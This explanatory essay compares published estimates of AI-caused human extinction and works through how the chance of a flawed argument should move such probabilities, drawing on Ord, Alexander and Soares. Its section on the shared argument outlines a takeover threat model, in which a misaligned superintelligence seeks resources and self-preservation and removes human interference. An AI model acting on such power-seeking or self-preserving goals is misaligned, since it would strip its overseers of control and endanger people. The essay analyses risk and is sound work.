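# Inside-view confidence and discounting for model error in estimates of AI catastrophe

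## The estimates and three explanations of the gap between them

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. AI researchers and members of the online rationalist community used the term for years before it reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Most people who state a figure are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system, so there are no past cases to count, and every estimate rests on argument and judgement.

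The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its president Nate Soares, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many machine learning scientists accept large parts of it. Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe above 95 percent, while many of those scientists say 10 to 20 percent. The reason for this gap is not obvious, since they agree on so much of the argument.

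### What each figure is a probability of

Yudkowsky gave his number to a New York Times reporter, and DT Next reprinted the resulting 2025 profile as *DoomsdAI*. He and Soares run the website If Anyone Builds It to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares's position in the table comes from a page on that site, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* Another page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI systems on human feedback. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is the source for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

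The newest estimates date from autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed and gave a numerical estimate. In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the odds at about even in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord published his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020).

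| Estimator and date | Probability | Event | Period and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, reported 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", not further specified | None stated |
| Yudkowsky, reported 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he was speaking to | None stated; the claim in his book's title is conditional on someone building superintelligence |
| Soares, with the 2025 book | No number; "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival | AI kills everyone | If people rush into creating smarter-than-human AI |
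| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | Reads as conditional on smarter-than-human AI; no end date |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% on his own reading; 10–20% after weighing other people's views | Existential threat; extinction | Three decades, for the lower figure |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20%; 46% | Most humans die; humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete |
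| Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Includes the chance that human-level AI does not arrive within a decade |
| Ord, 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next hundred years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| LeCun, reported 2026 | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None stated |

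Percentages understate how far apart the estimates near the top of the table are. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and 99.5 percent is odds of 199 to 1. To move from the first to the second, a person would need evidence about 1,800 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that is not. In odds, Irving's 50 percent is much closer to the 10 percent estimate, which differs from it by a factor of 9, than to Yudkowsky's, which differs by a factor of 199.

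Other people's estimates fall in between, so the estimators don't divide neatly into two camps. The collection at If Anyone Builds It lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, at 70 percent, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at over 80 percent. Hendrycks's estimate was about 20 percent two years earlier, which shows that one person can move across most of the range in a short time.

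The estimators also don't claim much precision. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling, and Irving disclaims precision in the essay where he gives his 50 percent estimate. news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reported that Hinton, at a press event in Vienna, placed himself between people who put extinction at zero and people who put it at 99 percent. He said that his 10 to 20 percent marks a serious possibility, and that things will probably go well if people do the right thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that inside the AI companies, a 10 percent figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Numbers chosen to convey seriousness are too imprecise for fine comparisons, so the difference between 10 and 20 percent probably means little, though the difference between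 10 and 99 percent still needs explaining.

Small differences matter even among the highest estimates. Hinton once described Yudkowsky as 99.999 percent sure, and Yudkowsky and Soares objected on their website that this would be "an insane degree of confidence". At 99.5 percent, humanity has a 1 in 200 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 100,000 at 99.999 percent. The argument's proponents therefore leave 500 times as much room for being wrong as Hinton's figure does.

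### The argument that most of them share

The classical argument, as given in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), starts from the power of general intelligence. Once developers can build AI that does science and engineering as well as people do, it will soon do them far better, which will give it a decisive advantage over humanity. Developers do not know how to make such a system pursue the goals they intend, because present training methods shape its outward behaviour without revealing its internal aims. A system with unintended goals will still find it useful to gather resources and remove threats, since those steps help with nearly any ambitious goal. People depend on the same resources and could interfere, so they lose control and probably die. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that this requires no hostility, because people tend to die as a side effect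 if AIs care nothing for them and use the world's resources for their own ends. The last premise is that society will not stop the race or solve the technical problem in time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes from these premises that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe.

People with much lower figures repeat large parts of this argument. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), wrote that self-preservation and the pursuit of power may emerge as useful steps towards almost any goal, and that more than a decade of alignment research had produced little to reassure him. Ord, in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, a book extract published in Nautilus, wrote that the most plausible existential risk from AI comes from researchers succeeding in building agents more intelligent than humans. Hubinger,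 whose estimate is "over 10 percent", wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which is close to MIRI's premise. LeCun, the exception in the table, rejects the argument, so his low estimate is unsurprising.

### Inside view, outside view and model uncertainty

Two careful people, or one person on two occasions, can estimate different probabilities for the same event. Suppose a commuter wants to catch the 8:40 train. She will leave at 8:20, the walk takes fifteen minutes and the road is clear, so she puts her chance at 95 percent. That number is her credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. She reached it by taking the inside view, which means reasoning about the causes at work in this case. She could instead take the outside view, which means estimating from how similar cases turned out. She caught the train on fifteen of twenty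 similar mornings, so she would then answer 75 percent.

There is also some chance that she looked at last year's timetable, in which case even careful reasoning about the walk is useless. Her 95 percent does not include this possibility, because she assumed the timetable was right. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the argument or model behind a number is sound. The outside view covers some of it indirectly, since the count of fifteen out of twenty already includes past mornings when she misread the timetable.

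There are no comparable past cases for superintelligence. Anyone who wants an outside view has to base it on the track record of similar arguments or forecasters, or on the opinions of other informed people.

### Discounting, disagreement or different questions

The gap may come from what estimators do with an argument after following it. On this explanation, both groups would reach similar, high numbers if they reasoned only from the causes at work. Yudkowsky and Soares report roughly that number, while the scientists at 10 to 20 percent lower it first because a long chain of reasoning about something new may contain a mistake and because colleagues they respect are less worried. Hinton's two figures fit this explanation, since he says he moves from over 50 percent to 10 to 20 percent out of regard for other people's views. But "more than 50 percent" could mean 55 or 95, so it does not establish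 that his estimate before that adjustment matches Yudkowsky's.

The side with the higher estimates may also allow for the chance of error. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* discusses the objection that a single unnoticed mistake could run through many arguments and make them all fail together. The author is sympathetic to this objection, calls the outlook "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and denies that uncertainty about the future rules out such a view. If discounting explains the gap, the two groups must discount by different amounts, and their reasons for those amounts matter.

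A plainer explanation is that the groups disagree about the premises. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on questions nobody has settled, and the estimators do disagree about some of its steps. MIRI's author expects AI to overtake human scientists at once or very quickly. Christiano long believed that the technology would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Gradual progress would leave time to notice and correct failures, so someone who expects it has a specific reason to give a lower estimate. In 2023, Bengio was "quite confident" that developers could build useful and safe superhuman systems without goals or agency, although he added that someone could easily turn such a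 system into an agent.

Disagreement about a premise and discounting for model error can both lower someone's estimate of AI catastrophe, and they are hard to tell apart from the estimate alone. The difference is whether the person can say which step fails. Someone who thinks existing defences would probably stop a rogue AI doubts a particular premise, and evidence about those defences should change their estimate. The same evidence would leave most of the doubt in place if the person has model uncertainty, meaning that they accept each step but hold back because long arguments often go wrong.

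The remaining explanation is that the figures are estimates of different events. In a single statement, Christiano gives a 20 percent chance that most people die and a 46 percent chance that the future is irreversibly spoiled, both measured from the building of AI that makes human labour obsolete. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom), though the second is more than twice the first.

Comparing percentages can also mislead when the estimates cover different periods. Hinton put the risk of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, after Hubinger's post, he told the BBC that 10 percent within a single decade was not an unreasonable estimate, as *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported. At a constant rate, 10 percent per decade adds up to 27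 percent over thirty years (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), which is above his earlier range. The rate need not be constant, though, and Hinton insists that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The condition matters most of all. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that something else happens, for example that someone builds superintelligence. An unconditional estimate includes the chance that it does not happen. If catastrophe requires superintelligence, the two are related by

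P(catastrophe within ten years) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(catastrophe within ten years, given superintelligence within ten years).

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence at 95 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 20 percent, should put the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 19 percent. That estimate sounds moderate, even though the person fully agrees with the classical argument.

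Bengio's estimate is a real example of this effect. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he "got around, like, 20 percent". His inputs included a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human-level capability within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that either the AI or people using it would then act against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25 percent, so something else must have brought his estimate down to around 20.

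His FAQ of the month before suggests what that was. He invited readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society makes no relevant regulatory change. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford. Given A, P(B) is the chance that someone deliberately instructs such a system to do something catastrophic, and P(C) the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defences nevertheless protect humanity. The risk is then

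P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent given A. The interview's "more than 50 percent" corresponds roughly to this bracket, and its 50 percent to P(A), although "human-level" and "superhuman at an affordable price" are different thresholds. If P(A) and the bracket are both 0.5, a total of 20 percent requires a last factor of 0.8 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20), which means a 20 percent chance that defences hold. If the bracket is 0.6, that chance must be one third.

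This is a reconstruction, since Bengio doesn't give his own values for the four terms in his FAQ. Loose rounding could also explain the difference, as could his advice to average the whole product over a range of expert answers, because an average of products need not equal the product of the averages.

On any of these readings, the conditional figure is well above the figure people quote. If catastrophe requires human-level AI within the decade, dividing Bengio's 20 percent by the 50 percent chance of getting it gives 40 percent. Changing the question therefore doubles his estimate but leaves it far below 95 percent. The rest of the gap must come from his estimates of how likely misuse, misalignment and failed defences were, or from discounting already included in them.

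Conditions make a bigger difference in Christiano's more recent statements. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote, as Axios reported, that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects a permanent loss of control, and that most people could then die. His expectation about loss of control is close to the classical conclusion. The hope in his earlier figures could come largely from the chance that alignment improves before anyone builds superintelligence.

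Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint on their website about single p(doom) figures. They would prefer several probabilities, each for a different response by society, because one number cannot distinguish people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but will not. Timing also matters to their side. The writer of MIRI's list said he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with human-like breadth) was 200 years away.

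The sooner a person expects superintelligence, the less of the gap this can explain. Irving expects it in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. If, for example, that means a 90 percent chance within the decade, and the catastrophe would follow within the same decade, his 50 percent conditional estimate becomes 45 percent unconditionally. To reconcile a 10 percent estimate for the decade with a conditional 95 percent, a person would have to give superintelligence only about a 10.5 percent chance of arriving in that time. Hubinger's "over 10 percent" is a lower bound, so it doesn't determine his conditional estimate. If someone expects superintelligence within a few years and still says 10 to 20 percent for the decade, the form of the question explains very little of their difference from Yudkowsky. The rest must come from the premises, discounting,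 or a belief that the harm would take longer to arrive.

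## How the chance of a flawed argument changes a probability

You can calculate how much a possible mistake in an argument should change an estimate if you supply two extra probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out the method in *Probing the Improbable* (2008; journal publication 2010) for scientific reports that put the chance of a disaster close to zero. Their paper is about physics experiments, but the arithmetic is the same for an argument that puts the chance close to one.

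### The formula

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The people who wrote the report could not include the chance that their reasoning was mistaken, so their number is P(X|A), the probability of X given A. A reader deciding whether to worry needs P(X), the probability of X whether or not the argument is sound.

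If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The reader has to supply P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, and the fallback probability P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound. The fallback probability is rarely 0 or 1, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

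Ord and colleagues give an example with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. P(X) is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Out of a million such reports, on average, a thousand contain a flaw, and one of those thousand experiments ends in catastrophe. The other 999,000 together account for about a thousandth of a catastrophe, so if a catastrophe does happen, it is almost certainly in a case where the argument was flawed.

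An error rate of one in a thousand is a generous assumption for scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that other scientists notice, so the true error rate is probably higher.

The formula is a weighted average, so P(X) always lies between P(X|A) and the fallback probability. It can also be written as

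P(X) = P(X|A) − P(not A) × [P(X|A) − P(X|not A)].

Doubt about an argument moves its estimate towards the fallback, the probability one would assign if the argument were flawed. The size of the move is the chance of error times the distance between the two probabilities. Doubt raises the estimates that Ord and colleagues study because nearly any fallback is higher than one in a billion. They note that doubt also lowers an estimate when the argument is for an extremely high probability.

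### Errors of theory, model and calculation

P(A) is hard to judge as a single number, so Ord and colleagues split it into three. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory, such as Newtonian mechanics. She then builds a model, which includes the asteroid's position and speed and a decision about which other planets to take into account. Finally she does the calculation. The argument is sound if the theory (T) and the model (M) are adequate for the purpose and the calculation (C) is correct. Whether she makes an arithmetical slip does not depend on whether her theory is right, so

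P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Each kind of error has occurred in serious work. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one isotope, lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

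Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues derive a dose error rate of about 1 to 2 percent from studies of hospital drug charts. They acknowledge that risk analysts are probably more careful than busy hospital staff, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

The classical argument contains very little calculation, so an error is more likely to lie in its theory or its model. The claim that a capable agent will seek resources whatever its goals are belongs to the theory. The claim that present training methods will produce such an agent, with goals that nobody intended, belongs to the model because it applies the theory to a particular technology. Someone who gives the theory a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model 90 percent if the theory is adequate, and the reasoning that connects them 99 percent should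 put P(A) at about 0.80 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). These numbers are illustrative, but three fairly confident judgements like these still leave about a one-in-five chance of error.

### The collider safety argument

Ord and colleagues test their method on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. They first look at an older, less powerful machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared its collisions could create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. In 1999 physicists answered this fear with an argument from astronomy. Cosmic rays collide in space all the time. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars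 than they do. The physicists calculated from this that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 percent. That is 1.5 million times the published bound, so the error term in the formula stays below the bound only if the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is less than about one in 1.5 million. That might well be true, but the astronomical argument does not support it.

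The physicist Kent (2003) had already criticized the bounds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Kent noted that they depended on assumptions about how strangelets form, move and interact, and that neither of the two groups that published bounds had quantified its confidence in those assumptions. The second group had at first presented the astronomical evidence as sufficient reassurance on its own. It withdrew that claim after Kent's criticism but still found the theoretical case against strangelets compelling.

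In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider's safety case. Nobody could be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The collider had already been running for five years. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The argument was flawed even though the experiment was, as far as anyone can tell, safe, which is why P(not A) and the fallback probability have to be estimated separately.

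### High and low estimates of AI catastrophe

Here, X means that AI causes a catastrophe, and A means that the classical argument is sound. All figures are conditional on someone building superintelligence.

Suppose the argument makes catastrophe 99 percent likely if it is sound, and a reader gives it an 80 percent chance of being sound. With a fallback of 5 percent (the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound), the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 80 percent. A fallback of 50 percent gives 89 percent, and a fallback of 90 percent gives 97 percent. The table shows results for other levels of trust in the argument.

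| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 5% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 40% | 43% | 70% | 94% |
| 10% | 14% | 55% | 91% |

Lowering an estimate from 99 percent to 15 percent takes more than ordinary doubt about the argument. With a fallback of 5 percent, P(A) has to be (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.99 − 0.05), or about 0.11. Even with a fallback of zero, P(A) could be no higher than 0.15 / 0.99, or about 0.15. People who give an argument so low a probability have rejected it, in the usual sense of the word, and they should be able to say what is wrong with it or who persuaded them.

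This counts against the simplest version of the discounting explanation. A scientist who finds the classical argument convincing, but allows that convincing arguments sometimes fail, will end up well above 20 percent. Estimates of 10 to 20 percent also require another reason, such as a specific objection to a premise, deference to less worried colleagues, or a substantial chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the period. Bengio's 20 percent included the last of these, and his conditional figure of about 40 percent requires a P(A) of about 0.37 with the same fallback of 5 percent. He would still have to doubt the argument more than he believed it, but much less than if 20 percent were his conditional figure.

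The estimates above 90 percent also strictly limit how much a person can doubt the argument. Suppose catastrophe is certain if the argument is sound. To hold 95 percent overall, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the argument is unsound can give it at most a 5.6 percent chance of being unsound. The limit rises to 10 percent if that fallback probability is 50 percent, and to 25 percent if it is 80 percent. For the 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky gave, the limits are about 0.6, 1 and 2.5 percent. Each limit covers all errors of theory, model and reasoning combined. Very high estimates are therefore much easier to defend if catastrophe is likely even when the classical argument fails.

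The discount applies only to a number that leaves out the chance of error. If Yudkowsky reached 99.5 percent after allowing for his own mistakes, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. In that case, the right response is to ask how he arrived at such a small chance of error.

The possibility of a flawed argument affects very low estimates just as much. Suppose an argument that AI is safe puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. If the argument has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is unsound, the total is 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 percent. That is about a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes a similar point without numbers in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026). He argues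 that the story in which humans stay in power can also fail in many ways, and that nobody should assume they have listed them all.

All these results depend on the fallback, which is the hardest number to supply. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology offers a way to do without it. He records the unreliable part of an expert's judgement as ignorance and gives it no probability. In his example, an expert is 20 percent certain of catastrophe and 80 percent certain that there will be none, and an analyst considers the expert 30 percent reliable. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3, which leaves 6 percent for catastrophe, 24 percent against it and 70 percent ignorance. Lohn calls the 6 percent Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports catastrophe. Adding the 70 percent ignorance gives 76 percent, which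 he calls Plausibility, the degree to which the evidence doesn't rule catastrophe out.

Applied to the classical argument with 80 percent reliability, the same method gives a Belief of 79 percent and a Plausibility of 99 percent. The formula gives the same results with fallbacks of 0 and 100 percent, so for a single argument Lohn's two numbers are the ends of the range that the fallback could produce. With 11 percent reliability, the range runs from 11 percent to almost 100. A person who trusts the argument that little has learned almost nothing from it about how dangerous AI is. If they put the probability at 15 percent, they have some other reason to think AI would be fairly safe. The drawback of the method is that a range this wide gives little help in deciding what to do.

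### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The essayist Scott Alexander (2010) reached the same idea from everyday cases in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and calls this the confidence internal to the model. His external confidence, or how sure he would be that the incumbent wins, is much lower, because programmers write bugs and staff attach results to the wrong candidate far more often than once in a billion times.

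Alexander says he would have put the incumbent's chance at about 50 percent without the model, so if the model is worthless, he returns to that estimate. This is his reply to the objection that a bug could just as easily have made the model's figure too low. He compares the model to a hallucinating stranger who reports that an angel gave the incumbent the same odds. Nobody would accept the stranger's figure on the grounds that the angel was equally likely to have erred in either direction.

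Alexander's fallback is therefore whatever a person believed before hearing the argument, which limits how far the argument can lower their estimate. People in an online discussion had put the chance that the LHC would destroy the world as low as 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions harmlessly for billions of years. Alexander answered that if they were 99 percent sure of that argument, it could reduce the estimate they held before considering it by a factor of 100 at most, because the 1 percent chance that the argument was wrong would leave at least a hundredth of that estimate.

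The same limit applies to the chance of survival. If a person gives the classical argument an 80 percent chance of being sound, it can lower their estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a factor of five at most. If they started at 95 percent, their new estimate should be at least 19 percent.

Alexander makes an exception for cases like a lottery with a billion players. One player, Bob, has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and the possibility that the lottery is rigged doesn't raise that chance, since nobody has reason to think it is rigged in his favour. The formula gives the same result because the fallback is also one in a billion. Finding a mistake in a calculation is not evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the adjustment can be no larger than the difference between the fallback and the original estimate.

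Earlier in 2010, the blogger komponisto argued in *Advancing Certainty* that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. Komponisto (2010) was responding to a cautious remark by Yudkowsky, who had written that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto thought this image was misleading because a probability should measure the strength of the evidence, and anyone making a million statements would make mistakes from fatigue. He suggested picturing a computer that holds a person's model of the world and works through thousands of cases without getting tired or embarrassed.

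His main point was that an estimate of the chance that the model is wrong needs reasons, like any other belief. "Science has been wrong before" is a weak reason once people know why it was wrong. Once scientists have found Kelvin's mistake and can avoid repeating it, his failure is weaker evidence against their own predictions. Komponisto told Alexander in the comments that social pressure had once led him to replace a 1 in 1,000 estimate in the Amanda Knox murder case with a more cautious one, even though his detailed knowledge of the case justified the original.

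Alexander was not persuaded. He replied that a modern physicist who has learned from Kelvin's mistakes belongs with earlier scientists who had learned from their own predecessors, and that this group might include Kelvin. He suggested checking whether the best physicists of 1950 had made more successful predictions than those of 1850. He also doubted that komponisto could judge a thousand trials with that much confidence and be wrong only once. On a calibration test the day before, Alexander had missed two of the ten questions he was 96 percent sure of.

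Ten questions are too few to settle anything, and neither man produced the comparison of physicists. Komponisto is still right to demand reasons, and the demand applies to both sides of the AI debate. The general record of human error can justify giving the classical argument a 10 or 20 percent chance of being unsound, but not plausibly the 89 percent needed to reach an estimate of 15 percent, because most carefully examined arguments don't fail that often. Someone whose estimate is 99.5 percent has to explain why the argument is so much more reliable than other long arguments about new subjects. It is harder for them than for a physicist to learn from past mistakes, as komponisto recommends, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and found out which predictions were wrong.

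### When a second argument helps

More arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the discount, because independent arguments are less likely to all be unsound than a single argument is to be unsound. Suppose each argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and catastrophe is 99 percent likely if at least one is sound and 5 percent likely if none is. With two independent arguments, the chance that both are unsound is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 95 percent, compared with 80 percent for one argument. A third independent argument raises it to 98 percent.

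The second argument raises the fallback for the first, because it makes catastrophe 80 percent likely even if the first fails. Putting 0.80 in the formula as that fallback gives the same 95 percent. Anyone who discounts the classical argument therefore has to consider what other reasons for worry would remain.

Physicists used this method to assess the LHC, which critics feared would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, and Ord and colleagues describe how each later argument partly covers the possibility that the previous one fails. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, the cosmic-ray evidence would still be reassuring unless black holes could quickly lose their electric charge. In that case, those made by cosmic rays might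 fly straight through the Earth. Second, present physics suggests that black holes unable to evaporate could not lose their charge either. Third, Giddings and Mangano showed that even if this is wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers can still see.

The first two arguments rely on the current understanding of black holes, so one mistake in it could defeat both. The third relies on observations of old stars, so it adds more protection than another theoretical argument would.

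A shared premise limits how much extra arguments can help. Suppose again that two arguments each have an 80 percent chance of being sound, but both need a premise that has an 85 percent chance of being true. The rest of each argument must then have about a 94 percent chance of being sound (0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.80). Both arguments fail if the shared premise is false, a 15 percent chance, or if the premise is true and the rest of each argument fails, which adds only 0.3 percent. The chance that both fail is therefore about 15 percent, compared with 4 percent when they were independent. The second argument raises the estimate of catastrophe from 80 to just under 85 percent, and further arguments that need the same premise cannot raise it above 85 percent.

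A long list of arguments may reflect how hard someone searched, because people notice arguments that support what they already believe. A contributor to the online discussion *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* says that when someone presents a hundred arguments for doom, the easiest response is to ignore them and think of a hundred for the opposite conclusion. The calculation above avoids this problem only if the fallback and each argument's chance of being sound already account for the arguments on the other side.

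Proponents of the classical argument often say that there are many routes to catastrophe. How much this supports their high estimates depends on what the routes have in common. If every route requires that developers fail to give AI the goals they intend, the total probability of catastrophe cannot exceed the chance that they fail, however many routes there are. Bengio's FAQ describes a route that could occur even if developers solved alignment, in which a person deliberately orders an obedient AI to do something catastrophic. But catastrophe from either misuse or misalignment still requires AI powerful enough to overcome humanity's defences, so a mistake about that would weaken the case for both.

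## What the estimates above 90 percent rest on

Critics often suspect that people with very high estimates take their probability from a single argument without adjusting it for other considerations. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere distinguishes the probability that an argument yields from the probability a person holds all things considered. His "weak impression" was that some of the most alarmed people never move from the first to the second.

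Soares has described the reasoning behind his estimate in enough detail to test it. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90 percent "in our lifetimes". The figure is unconditional, so it allows for the chance that AGI arrives late or never. It excludes deliberate misuse, which Soares expected to be a moderate and manageable risk if humanity got everything else right.

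### Soares's three groups of requirements

Soares believes that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is a narrow target. He wrote the post because people kept thinking he believed the reverse, that catastrophe was a narrow target humanity would somehow hit, and they couldn't understand his confidence. He thinks survival is conjunctive, meaning it needs several things to happen together. On this view ruin is disjunctive, because any one of several things is enough to cause it.

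One of Soares's three groups of requirements concerns the state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early, limited AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organization has to know of it and accept it. Governments must not get in the way, and the organization needs enough time to build, align and use the system. Soares thinks having that time probably means either that it is years ahead of everyone else or that all its rivals are cautious and avoid putting pressure on one another.

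Another group of conditions concerns the technical work. Alignment researchers have to be central to how the AGI is built, and they have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Their results have to build on one another without requiring decades of sequential work. They must do much of this before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one while they finish.

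The last group concerns the organization. Its managers must be able to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one while experts disagree and competitors are close behind. Staff who see warning signs need enough influence to be heard. The team must not split up or leak its methods, because leaks could shrink a three-year lead to six months.

Soares calls this a toy model and says the requirements partly trade off against each other. For instance, a good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the problem altogether, perhaps by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. Because of that possibility, the chance of survival can't fall below some minimum however many requirements are added, though Soares thinks the minimum is low.

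### How much depends on human competence

Multiplying the chances of meeting each of these requirements would give a tiny probability of survival, but Soares knows that this would be a mistake. He had warned against the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps. He raises the objection that he is now doing this to survival, and he concedes that the requirements are correlated, since a civilization able to meet one is more likely to meet the others.

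The correlation makes a large difference. Suppose there are three requirements, each with a 30 percent chance. If they are independent, humanity survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. Now suppose they share a cause. There is a 25 percent chance that humanity turns out to be competent about AGI, in which case it meets each requirement with probability 0.9, and otherwise it meets each with probability 0.1. Each requirement still has a 30 percent chance overall (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3), but the chance of meeting all three is

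0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.18.

Survival is now almost seven times as likely, although the chance of meeting each requirement has not changed. The difference grows with the number of requirements. With ten, the independent calculation gives about a 6 in a million chance of survival, and the shared-cause calculation gives 9 percent. Soares accepts this consequence, writing that no number of extra problems can push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

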